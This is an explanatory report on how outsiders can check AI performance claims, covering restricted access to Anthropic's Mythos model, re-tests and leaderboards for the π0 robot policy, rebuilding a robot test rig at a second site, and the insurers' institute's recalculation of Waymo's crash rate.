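The risk of misuse is a good reason to restrict a model like Mythos Preview. The policy institute IAPS argued in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that governments should treat it as an urgent national security risk. Epoch AI expected that if abilities like the model's became widely available, developers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Letting everybody test Anthropic's claim would have been more dangerous the more accurate the claim was.

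That argument applies to the model and the details of unrepaired flaws, but not to summary figures. Anthropic and its partners could publish how much computing they used per confirmed flaw, how many reports were false alarms, and how an older model did on the same code. These figures wouldn't help an attacker much, and they would largely answer the question that Epoch AI had to leave open.

The worry about competitors is harder to assess. Anthropic's redactions protect its profits, but if rapid progress is dangerous, withholding methods that would speed up other companies also avoids adding to the danger. Readers can't see the redacted passages, so they can't tell which ones would have helped a competitor.

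OpenAI's disclosure suggests that companies can publish summary measurements. From thirteen loss figures, competitors can learn how fast OpenAI's base models improved, but not how it trained them. Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, presented the curve as a response in kind to OpenAI's disclosure and hoped that companies could agree on shared measures for slowing development. Kaplan also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The curve therefore replaces only some of the evidence that METR saw.

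For the rest, most people have to decide how far they trust METR. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shifted towards expecting AI to automate AI research sooner, provided the assessment is taken "at face value". Mowshowitz wanted Congress to obtain the full version, and some bills now before Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A second evaluator with the same access could redo METR's analysis and publish only its own estimate, which would test METR's judgment without giving competitors any more of Anthropic's data.

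## The π0 robot policy tested in other laboratories

Outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's permission. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead published the weights of its robot policy π0 ("pi-zero") in February 2025, so anyone with a suitable robot could try it. A laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials. On average, the robot got 42.3% of the way through its task, and the testers were impressed.

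### What π0 does and what the company claimed

π0 takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put carrot in bowl" and the current positions of the robot's joints. It puts out motor commands, up to 50 per second. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), the company started from a model with 3 billion parameters that had learned from text and images on the web. It then trained the model on recordings of robots at work, including its own recordings from eight kinds of robot.

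The company tested π0 on five tasks with its own robots and gave partial credit, so a robot that cleared half the objects from a table scored 50%. π0's scores ranged from 75% for taking toast out of a toaster to 100% for folding shirts. Two competing models, OpenVLA and Octo, scored zero on four of the tasks and at most 34% on the easiest.

Few laboratories own those robots. Physical Intelligence (2025) therefore released several versions of π0 along with the code and the base weights. One version, π0-FAST-DROID, was made for DROID, a standard setup of one Franka arm, a gripper and cameras that several universities already had. The company warned that π0 "may or may not work for you", because it had developed the policy for different robots.

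*FAST* (2025), the company's paper on this version, explains that the policy plans one second of movement at a time, in 15 steps. The robot carries out 8 or all 15 steps before the policy processes new images. Physical Intelligence trained the policy on 75,000 recordings from DROID's public collection and scored it in 44 trials in a setting that was not in the training data. Researchers also tried it at UC Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Washington, where they filmed successes and failures but did not measure success rates. They concluded that the policy could "competently perform simple manipulation tasks" in many settings, though it was "far from perfect".

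### More than 300 trials in a Pennsylvania kitchen

GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025) describes how the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory set up its re-test. The team used a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm that can lift 3 kg, fitted with a two-finger gripper. One camera recorded from the side, and a smaller one was mounted on the wrist. A computer with a 48-gigabyte graphics card ran the policy, and a second computer controlled the arm. The team did not have to calibrate the cameras or tune anything for the room, and found the setup "refreshingly easy".

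The testers worked in a kitchen and made up tasks as they went along. They moved the cameras, rearranged the objects and looked for unusual cases that might defeat the policy. They called this "vibe-checking", a term for judging a chatbot by talking to it about whatever comes to mind. For each type of task they reported the average progress and the share of trials that fully succeeded:

| Type of task | Average progress | Success rate |
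|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 38.4% | 24% |
| Pouring | 52.3% | 24% |
| Drawers, doors and lids | 37.8% | 28.5% |
| Folding fabric and paper | 47.0% | 19.4% |
| YCB, a standard set of household objects | 53.5% | 24% |
| Working with a person | 53.5% | 24% |
| Coffee machines | 8.0% | Not given |

Some of these figures may be copying errors. Four types of task have the same success rate, and two of those also have the same average progress. For YCB objects, the laboratory lists success rates for five separate instructions, which average 18%, not 24%.

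Results varied widely within each type of task. The robot made 90% progress with small objects such as marker pens and 35% with large ones. It made 63% progress opening a drawer but only 14% opening a cabinet. It could pour from toy containers but couldn't pour water from a glass teapot, partly because the gripper couldn't hold the teapot firmly.

Rewording an instruction could raise the robot's success rate from 0% to 100%. When told to "close the toilet", a toy in the test kitchen, the robot wandered about and never succeeded, but it succeeded every time when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". GRASP Lab gives these rates without the number of attempts. With three attempts at each wording, chance alone would produce a split this clean about one time in ten. Other trials also suggest that wording matters. The robot put a can into the tray in 58.3% of trials when told to use "the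 red tray" and in none when told to use "the tray", although the trays may have differed. When the testers typed nonsense, it picked up marker pens, which make up a sixth of the objects in the DROID recordings.

The robot also often froze partway through a task, for example after grasping a drawer handle. The testers think this happens because the policy has no memory and usually picks the most common action for the current image. In most training images of a hand on a handle, nothing is moving, so the robot stays still. Physical Intelligence staff suggested adding some randomness to the choice of action. The robot also had no safety limits and sometimes hit or gripped a tester's hand.

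GRASP Lab cautioned that the trials were "not a rigorous benchmark" and that it had run them out of curiosity. It still considered a success rate of 20 to 50% on simple tasks "a major leap forward", because until recently nobody could download another group's controller, load it onto their own robot and expect it to do even simple things.

### What the re-test showed about the company's claims

The company's scores of 75 to 100% came from a different version of π0 on different robots and tasks, so the 42.3% doesn't contradict them. *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its next model, acknowledged that the company had evaluated π0 in settings that closely matched its training. Other laboratories could only repeat the company's tests on the same types of robot.

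The Pennsylvania trials partly supported the claim about DROID robots. The policy could do useful things in an unfamiliar kitchen without further training, but "competently" is a generous description of a robot that completed about a quarter of its pick-and-place trials and whose success could depend on the phrasing of the instruction or the camera's viewpoint. In its π0.5 announcement, the company was more precise, saying that the DROID version had worked in new environments only for "relatively simple skills like moving individual objects".

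The 42.3% average is hard to reproduce. With 300 independent trials, the standard error would be at most about 3 points, but a different choice of tasks could easily change the average by more than that. It would have been lower with more coffee-machine trials and higher with more drawer-closing trials. The testers were also looking for failures, so an ordinary user might get better results, though one who didn't know how to phrase instructions might get worse ones.

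The testers had contact with Physical Intelligence, which thanked three of the five GRASP Lab authors for making demonstration videos for its release. One of the company's researchers, Karl Pertsch, also commented on a draft of the laboratory's findings. This contact probably helped the team avoid setup mistakes that would have made the policy look worse, but the team still published a long list of failures.

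### How RoboArena ranks policies

A group of universities then tried to make such testing systematic. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of laboratories that all use the DROID robot but choose their own tasks. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, which the server picks at random and does not name. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs the policies one after the other from nearly the same starting position. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, states which was better and explains why.

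The policies run on their owners' computers and control the robot over the internet, so a company can enter a model without releasing its weights. A laboratory that runs a comparison for others earns one for its own policy. This divides up the work of testing, which has held back earlier attempts. In the newsletter article *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an organizer of a household-robot competition at Meta recalls that about 60 teams entered but the organizers tested only three entries on a real robot, and only briefly.

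The simplest way to turn paired results into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If A's ability is one unit higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. A computer finds the abilities that make the recorded results most probable. Policies that were never tested against each other can still be compared through opponents they have in common.

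This model ignores the task, and a task that is very easy or impossible reveals little about which policy is better. Atreya and Pertsch's team therefore sorts comparisons into groups of different difficulty. If $q_{A,t}$ is the chance that policy A completes a task from group $t$, and $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in that group, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t \, q_{A,t}\,(1 - q_{B,t})$$

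Each term is the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If A completes 60% of the tasks in a group and B completes 30%, A wins 42% of comparisons and B wins 12%. In the rest, both succeed or both fail. The value of $q_{A,t}$ depends on A's general ability, the difficulty of the group and how well that kind of task suits A. The computer estimates the groups from the results, together with the other unknowns, without labels set in advance.

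At launch, RoboArena had seven policies, evaluators at seven institutions and 612 paired comparisons. To check the method, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by average progress over all these trials and treated that ranking as the correct one. RoboArena's paired results came closer to this ranking than the conventional 44-trial test from the *FAST* paper did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This check somewhat favors RoboArena, because the correct ranking was partly based on the same paired trials.

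π0-FAST-DROID was the strongest of the seven policies. That supports the company's claim to have improved on earlier DROID policies, but all seven were built on π0 or on PaliGemma, the Google model that π0 started from. A ranking also doesn't measure how often the best policy succeeds. Nvidia publishes success rates from RoboLab, a simulated test, and says the test's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. On one set of RoboLab tasks, π0-FAST succeeded in 98 of 420 trials, or 23.3%. That is close to the Pennsylvania figures, but the tasks were different and the match may be a coincidence.

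RoboArena has grown since then. Its Hugging Face page offers public data releases from August 2025 and February 2026. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists a later release that contained 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 trials by 17 July 2026.

### Independence and manipulation

RoboArena has close ties to Physical Intelligence, whose policy ranked first. Pertsch, the company researcher who commented on the Pennsylvania draft, was one of RoboArena's three core contributors and ran some of the evaluations. Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn advised the project and co-authored the company's π0 and FAST papers. The RoboArena paper lists only university affiliations for Pertsch, Levine and Finn. Several Nvidia employees also co-authored it, and Nvidia has since entered its own policies. The Pennsylvania researchers took part too, so RoboArena is not a fully independent check on their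 findings.

The blind comparisons limit how much any one author can favor a policy, and outsiders can recalculate the ranking from the public data. Later results also show no sign of favoritism towards Physical Intelligence. In June 2026, the Chinese startup Spirit AI led with 1,924 points, ahead of two Nvidia entries with 1,881 and 1,763, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. If RoboArena uses the usual scale for such ratings, Spirit AI's 43-point lead means its policy would beat Nvidia's best about 56% of the time, and it would take roughly 250 direct comparisons to distinguish that from an even match. RoboArena's leaderboard marked Spirit AI's score as based on few samples, so it is premature to say that Spirit AI "dethroned" Nvidia.

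The same month, Pertsch (2026) said in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the project had seen evidence of manipulation and had taken steps against it. Some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, according to the newsletter article. This could distort the ranking if a team recognized its own policy and abandoned the comparisons it was losing. Teams could in principle recognize their policies, because they host them and could notice when their server becomes active. Atreya and colleagues had acknowledged at launch that they had not tested the system against evaluators who cheat.

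### Robot demonstrations that outsiders cannot repeat

Companies now make stronger claims about robots at work, where outsiders have much less access. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. An outsider would need the same models, the same robot and permission to work on the line to re-run that test. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of trials. The 95% Wilson interval would run from about 80% to 99% if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, and from about 95% to 97% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

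Physical Intelligence (2026) made similar claims about its customers in a February post, in which two of them described their own results with a later model, π0.6. Ultra, which builds warehouse robots, reported that one of its robots had packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people helped for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, reported that adding its data to the model's early training had halved the number of human interventions per load.

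These accounts come from companies that use the policy on paying customers' orders, which is a more practical test than putting a toy fish in a box. But both companies are business partners of Physical Intelligence, and both had adapted the model with their own data. Ultra published a continuous video of its shift, so viewers could check some of what happened, but they couldn't tell whether the shift was typical or the best of many.

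A company could allow more checking without releasing its weights by using remote connections like RoboArena's. But RoboArena could not check these claims, because all its trials use a single Franka arm at a table. A similar network for laundry or warehouse work would need several laboratories with the same, more specialized robots.

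## Rebuilding a robot test at a second site

The Pennsylvania laboratory and RoboArena both tried π0 on new tasks in new rooms, so a low score could come from the policy, the tasks or the room. A re-run would narrow down the cause, but another laboratory would first have to copy the physical test closely enough not to change the score. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, tried this at the University of Texas at Dallas with a test they had designed for copying.

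### How to copy the rig

The listed parts cost about $1,050, not including the computer that runs the policy. The robot is an SO-101, a small, partly 3D-printed arm that sells for about $200. The most expensive item is a $425 camera pointed down at the workspace. The camera on the arm's wrist is a $14 webcam. Toys and household objects cost just over $200.

The arm stands at the open side of a photographer's light box, a white tent 32 inches wide with three LED panels inside. The box keeps the lighting constant and hides the room. Software calculates the overhead camera's position from a printed marker beside the arm, and the builder moves the camera until it is within about 1 cm and 1 degree of its placement in the original rig. The software then lays a photograph from the original rig over the live picture, and the builder adjusts the camera until the two line up. For the wrist camera,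 the builder uses only the overlay.

Each arm also needs calibration. Its motors accept commands from 0 to 4095, but the same command can put two SO-101s in different positions because their motors have different starting points. The policy therefore gives each joint's position on a shared scale, $u_i$, from −180 to 180, and the software converts it for the particular arm:

$$a_i = a_i^{\text{offset}} + \frac{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}{2} \cdot \frac{u_i}{180}$$

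Here $a_i$ is the command for motor $i$, $a_i^{\text{offset}}$ is the motor's reading in a standard pose, and the other two values are its readings at the ends of the joint's range. If a motor reads 2,000 in the standard pose and has a range of 2,400 steps, a policy output of 45 becomes the command 2,300. On an arm whose motor reads 2,100 in that pose, the same output becomes 2,400.

The test has ten tasks, including putting toy bread on a plate, folding a towel and pressing a button a given number of times. Before each trial, the operator lays one of 90 reference photographs over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two images match. Fifty of the scenes resemble the training recordings, and the other 40 change something, such as the color of a bowl or the number of button presses.

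The photographs are needed because the person who sets out the objects can change the result. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of testers on two tasks. Testers who had built the model got higher success rates because they noticed where the robot did well and kept placing the object there. Testers who had only read the instructions got unstable results. Placing the objects to match a photograph gave steadier results than either group got, and steadier than those of the people who had recorded the training data.

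### Results from the second rig

A person with no experience of the test built a second rig at another location from the same types of parts. The Dallas team then used this rig to test four policies it had trained on the same 500 recordings of the task. ACT, a simple policy, learned only from those recordings, while SmolVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 started from models trained on much broader data. The team ran every scene three times on the first rig but only once on the second.

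| Policy | Familiar scenes, first rig | Familiar scenes, second rig | Changed scenes, first rig | Changed scenes, second rig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| π0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| SmolVLA | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| ACT | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Average success rates differed by at most 3 points between the two rigs, and the policies finished in the same order on both. Some of this close agreement is luck. On the first rig, π0.5's average on the familiar scenes varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 5 points, so two rounds on one rig would usually differ by more than the two rigs did. Because the team ran only one round on the second rig, it could have missed a real difference of about 10 points.

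Scores on individual tasks differed much more than the averages did. π0.5 stacked the blocks in 33% of trials on the first rig and 60% on the second, while its towel-folding rate fell from 100% to 80%. The second rig had only five trials per task in each set of scenes, so one trial changes a score by 20 percentage points. Most of these differences are probably noise, but some could be real and cancel out in the averages.

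Huang and colleagues describe the rigs as independently constructed, but the same group wrote the instructions, trained the policies and ran the trials on both. An outside laboratory might misread a step or buy slightly different parts. For example, the camera mount fits the pipes of one brand of light box, and other brands may need a redesigned mount. The group acknowledges that more laboratories should repeat the test. Those laboratories could do so without training their own policies, because the group has released its trained policies along with the code and recordings.

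### What a 2 cm camera shift did

The team also changed one condition at a time on three of the familiar tasks and ran 15 trials for each combination of policy, task and condition. In one test it switched off the lights in the box, leaving only dim light from the room. In another it moved the wrist camera 2 cm to the left.

| Policy and task | Standard rig | Box lights off | Wrist camera moved 2 cm |
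|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, folding a towel | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| π0.5, putting blocks in a box | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| π0.5, pressing a button | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| ACT, folding a towel | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

ACT failed every trial of the other two tasks under all three conditions.

Moving the camera hurt π0.5's performance at least as much as turning off the lights, probably because the policy had learned to judge distances from the wrist camera's picture and the camera had been in the same place in all 500 recordings. When the team added random errors of around 5 degrees to the arm's calibration, π0.5 missed the objects and completed none of the three tasks, though the team gives no trial count for this check.

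The changes also affected the gap between the two policies. On the standard rig, π0.5's success rate at folding the towel was 40 percentage points higher than ACT's. With the lights off, its lead grew to 67 points, and with the camera moved, the two policies tied. Running both policies on the same rig makes the comparison fair, but the gap may still differ on another rig.

Yakefu and colleagues are less worried about a test's surroundings. They changed the background or covered parts of some camera images, and the policies' planned movements stayed nearly the same. But this experiment used single images, and small errors can add up over a whole trial. Moving the camera, unlike changing the background, also shifts the objects in the picture.

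### Success rates in different papers

Several other groups have fine-tuned π0.5 for the SO-101, meaning that they trained it further on recordings of their own tasks. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested it at Hiroshima University. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes a small "farm" of these arms, and Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, included the arm in a larger project based in Singapore. The table shows each policy's success rate with a single SO-101 arm:

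| Test | Tasks | Recordings per task | π0.5 | ACT | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | 8 | 50 | 45% | 28% | 15% |
| Huang and colleagues, familiar scenes | 10 | 50 | 53% | 21% | 29% |
| Yu and Qiu | 4 | 100 | 56% | 34% | 33% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | 100 | 78% | Not tested | Not tested |

The π0.5 in the last row is not necessarily a better policy than the one in the first, because the groups used different tasks, amounts of training data and physical conditions. On one of the ArmnetBench rigs, the front camera was out of position for six of the seven policies. The Dallas results suggest that a mistake like this can lower a score considerably, though the Dallas team moved a different camera.

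Rankings reproduce more reliably than success rates, but not completely. π0.5 beat ACT and SmolVLA in all three tests that included them. SmolVLA beat ACT by 8 points in Dallas, but trailed it by one success in 80 trials in Hiroshima and by about 12 points in ArmnetBench.

A laboratory can also test a publicly available robot policy on a few tasks that other laboratories use, to check whether its own rig or fine-tuning lowers scores.

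### Shared robots

Outsiders can use someone else's rig instead of building a copy. RoboChallenge, which the company Dexmal runs with Hugging Face, offers ten robots over the internet and a set of 30 tasks. A user fine-tunes a policy on the recordings provided and runs it on their own computer, which receives the camera images and sends back commands. RoboChallenge's staff set out the objects, so every user gets the same robots and procedure. With ten trials per task, π0.5 completed 43% of its trials and π0 completed 28%.

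The organisers can't check which policy is running. Yakefu and colleagues admit that a user could enter a different model from the one named, or even have a person steer the robot. They publish recordings of the trials and encourage users to release their models. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes a stricter service, which tests policies in simulation and on three types of arm. Before a score appears on its public leaderboard, entrants must release the exact policy they tested. This lets others repeat the test but excludes companies that want to keep their policies secret.

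Someone also has to reset the objects after every trial. AutoEval, an earlier service, automates resetting and grading, but Huang and colleagues count only four tasks on it. ArmnetBench instead has one person supervise three rigs, which cost $359 to $477 each. Its creators estimate that resetting and grading took about 10 seconds per trial, or seven hours for all 2,518 trials, although the operators also had to watch the robots in between.

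ArmnetBench ran each task on only one rig, so nobody knows whether its nominally identical rigs would give the same scores. Some objects also wore out during testing, including a carton and the velcro on a cable holder, so even the original laboratory may be unable to repeat a physical test exactly.

RoboColosseum runs its tests at many different sites instead of trying to make the sites identical. Over 41 days, Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,699 blind paired comparisons, like RoboArena's, at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. The work required up to 30 full-time operators. The project has promised academic laboratories and partners 10,000 hours of free testing.

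To see whether the rankings depended on the sites, the team repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For the Franka arm and a two-armed robot, the two rankings matched on the order of about 85% of pairs. For the SO-101, they matched on only 59%, compared with 50% expected from random rankings. The SO-101 is cheap enough for many laboratories to copy, but its rankings depended heavily on which sites took part. Several of the project's authors also helped build MolmoAct2, which ranked first of the five robot policies in every category of task, although the comparisons were blind.

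More expensive robots are one way to reduce the noise. Yu and Qiu attribute some of the SO-101's variability to loose joints, inaccurate motors and poor repeatability. FurnitureBench, a test of furniture assembly, specifies a research-grade robot, its workspace and the objects it handles. This robot should repeat movements more precisely, but fewer laboratories can afford the setup, and Huang and colleagues consider FurnitureBench's range of tasks narrow.

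### Simulation

Nothing wears out in a simulation, and anyone with the same software can recreate a scene exactly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models write code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts and may keep the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

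OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano, but no model reliably loaded the dishwasher, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. A physical version of the test, with 100 attempts per model, would need a great deal of resetting and a robot that could survive the failures.

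But simulated cameras, friction and cloth differ from real ones, so a simulated success rate can't stand in for a real one. Nguyen and colleagues tested five robot policies on a real G1, running each policy 25 times on each of five tasks, including loading a washing machine. None of the 625 trials succeeded, though the policies completed between 13% and 23% of the steps on average. The systems and most of the tasks were different, so the gap between these results and Astra's 61% doesn't measure the error in the simulation.

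Nvidia's RoboLab results suggest that policy rankings may carry over from simulation to real robots better than success rates do. Simulation is therefore most useful for comparing many policies cheaply, while a claim about a robot's success rate in a factory still needs testing on the real robot.

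## Waymo's crash rate recalculated by the insurers' institute

Outsiders can repeat a tabletop robot test, but for a robotaxi fleet they can usually only re-analyze the data. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group funded by car insurers, published a re-analysis of crash data for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The institute found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

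### Waymo's claim and its method

Waymo publishes its safety data online. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). It also reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

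Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Its researchers calculate the human crash rate from police records and official mileage estimates, leaving out freeways. They raise the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. They also give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, since dense areas usually have more crashes per mile.

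Both rates count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total. The usual national statistics count crashes instead. In 2022, American police recorded about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would therefore overstate the relative risk of its cars by more than 70%.

Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, first with data from 7.1 million miles of driving and later with data from 56.7 million. The company also publishes files with the miles driven in each city, the federal report number of each crash and the data behind the location adjustment. Anyone can use these files to repeat the calculation, which would reveal an arithmetic mistake but would not test Waymo's choice of human benchmark.

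Insurance claims are another measure, and they reflect who was responsible for a crash. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo (2024) reported nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Based on Swiss Re's records, human drivers would have had 78 and 26, so the reductions were 88% and 92%. Compared with newer cars with better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. However, both injury claims were still open, and two is so few that, allowing for chance, the true reduction in injury claims could be as small as 72%.

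Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the study as an unpaid partnership. Four of the study's six authors had also written Waymo's paper at 7.1 million miles, so it was not an outside check. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the insurance trade body NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before insurers price automated miles differently.

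### From 1,692 federal records to 64 crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, recalculated Waymo's crash rate for IIHS with their own human benchmark. They took the self-driving cars' crashes from the federal reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of it. Each record has standard fields, such as the car's speed and the worst injury, and a written narrative. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

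The researchers downloaded 1,692 records covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies had filed updates or because two companies had reported the same crash, as General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise always did. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that had happened off public roads, were not really crashes or had occurred while a person was driving. They dropped two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

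Those 736 still could not be compared with police records, because more than half of all crashes in the United States go unreported. The three authors read the narratives and asked of each, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They were to imagine a car without expensive sensors or a company's name on its side. The answer was always yes if an airbag had deployed, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

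The narratives were often hard to judge because companies had redacted parts of nearly all of them and blacked out some completely. Damage descriptions were also vague, since "minor damage" can mean a scratch or a crushed door.

The researchers answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted every maybe as a crash, which raises the self-driving cars' crash rate. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo, and in 64 of those the Waymo car had no human driver.

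### The rates overall and by city

Waymo had published its driverless mileage by city and year. It came to 49.96 million miles for the study period, so the crash rate was

$$\frac{64}{49.96} = 1.28 \text{ per million miles}$$

For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues counted the drivers in police-reported crashes in the same four urban areas and divided by federal mileage estimates, leaving out freeways. There were 901,525 drivers in crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The reduction is

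$$1 - \frac{1.28}{4.06} = 0.68$$

The 95% interval runs from 60% to 75%. It covers chance variation but not mistakes in judging the narratives.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
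| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure rests on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human one.

Adding up the cities could have distorted the total, because Waymo and human drivers spread their miles differently. San Francisco, where the human rate is lowest, supplied 32% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city corrects for this:

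$$\frac{28.2 \times 4.63 + 16.0 \times 2.40 + 5.2 \times 4.01 + 0.6 \times 3.48}{50.0} \approx 3.84$$

At 3.84 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

The official figures for miles driven by humans also look doubtful in places. Between 2023 and 2024 they fell by 18% in Phoenix and rose by 29% around San Francisco, possibly because of an error or a change in state reporting. These two changes affect the result in opposite directions. Using the 2023 human rates for both years still gives a reduction of about 67%.

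The 35% figure for San Francisco is probably too low. Police records there show injuries in 53% of human crash involvements, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that California's records miss more minor crashes. Arizona also requires drivers to report damage above $300, while California's threshold is $1,000. Comparing only injury crashes avoids most of this problem. Waymo's injury crash rate was about 75% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix, although Waymo had only five injury crashes in San Francisco and seven in Phoenix.

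### How much depends on the authors' judgment

Teoh and colleagues say the subjective coding is perhaps their main limitation. Readers can use their published counts to see how much it matters. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents, and the researchers answered yes for 25 of these, maybe for 39 and no for 308.

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for people |
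|---|---|---|---|
| Yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Yes and maybe (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Estimated number with police involvement | about 83 | 1.66 | 59% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

Somebody had to read the narratives because, as the last row shows, an analyst who only divided the reports by the miles would conclude that Waymo's cars crash nearly twice as often as people do.

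The third row comes from the researchers' own check. Some reports mention police involvement, such as an investigation. Across all companies, this included 68% of the incidents the researchers had coded yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. The noes are so numerous that 16% of them is about 92 incidents, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 the researchers counted. They nevertheless took the percentages as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless incidents gives the 83 in the table. That figure is probably too high, because police may attend a bump involving a driverless taxi that two human drivers would have settled between themselves.

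Waymo would be no better than human drivers only if about 128 of the 308 "no" judgments, or 42%, were wrong. So many errors seem unlikely, since many of these cases were very minor contacts.

The companies also write the crash narratives, a concern that matters more for assigning blame than for the crash rate. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. The writer Kai Williams read six months of Waymo's federal reports for the newsletter Understanding AI and found the car at least partly at fault in four of 45 incidents, according to Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*. Both judgments depend largely on Waymo's account of the incidents.

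### Cars with nobody in them

In February 2026, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety criticised Waymo's own statistics in a letter to a Senate committee. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that the group had found the car had no passengers in 45% of the crashes Waymo reported. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers its injury rate regardless of how well it drives.

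Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of the benefit, but replies that it also counts injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the benefit.

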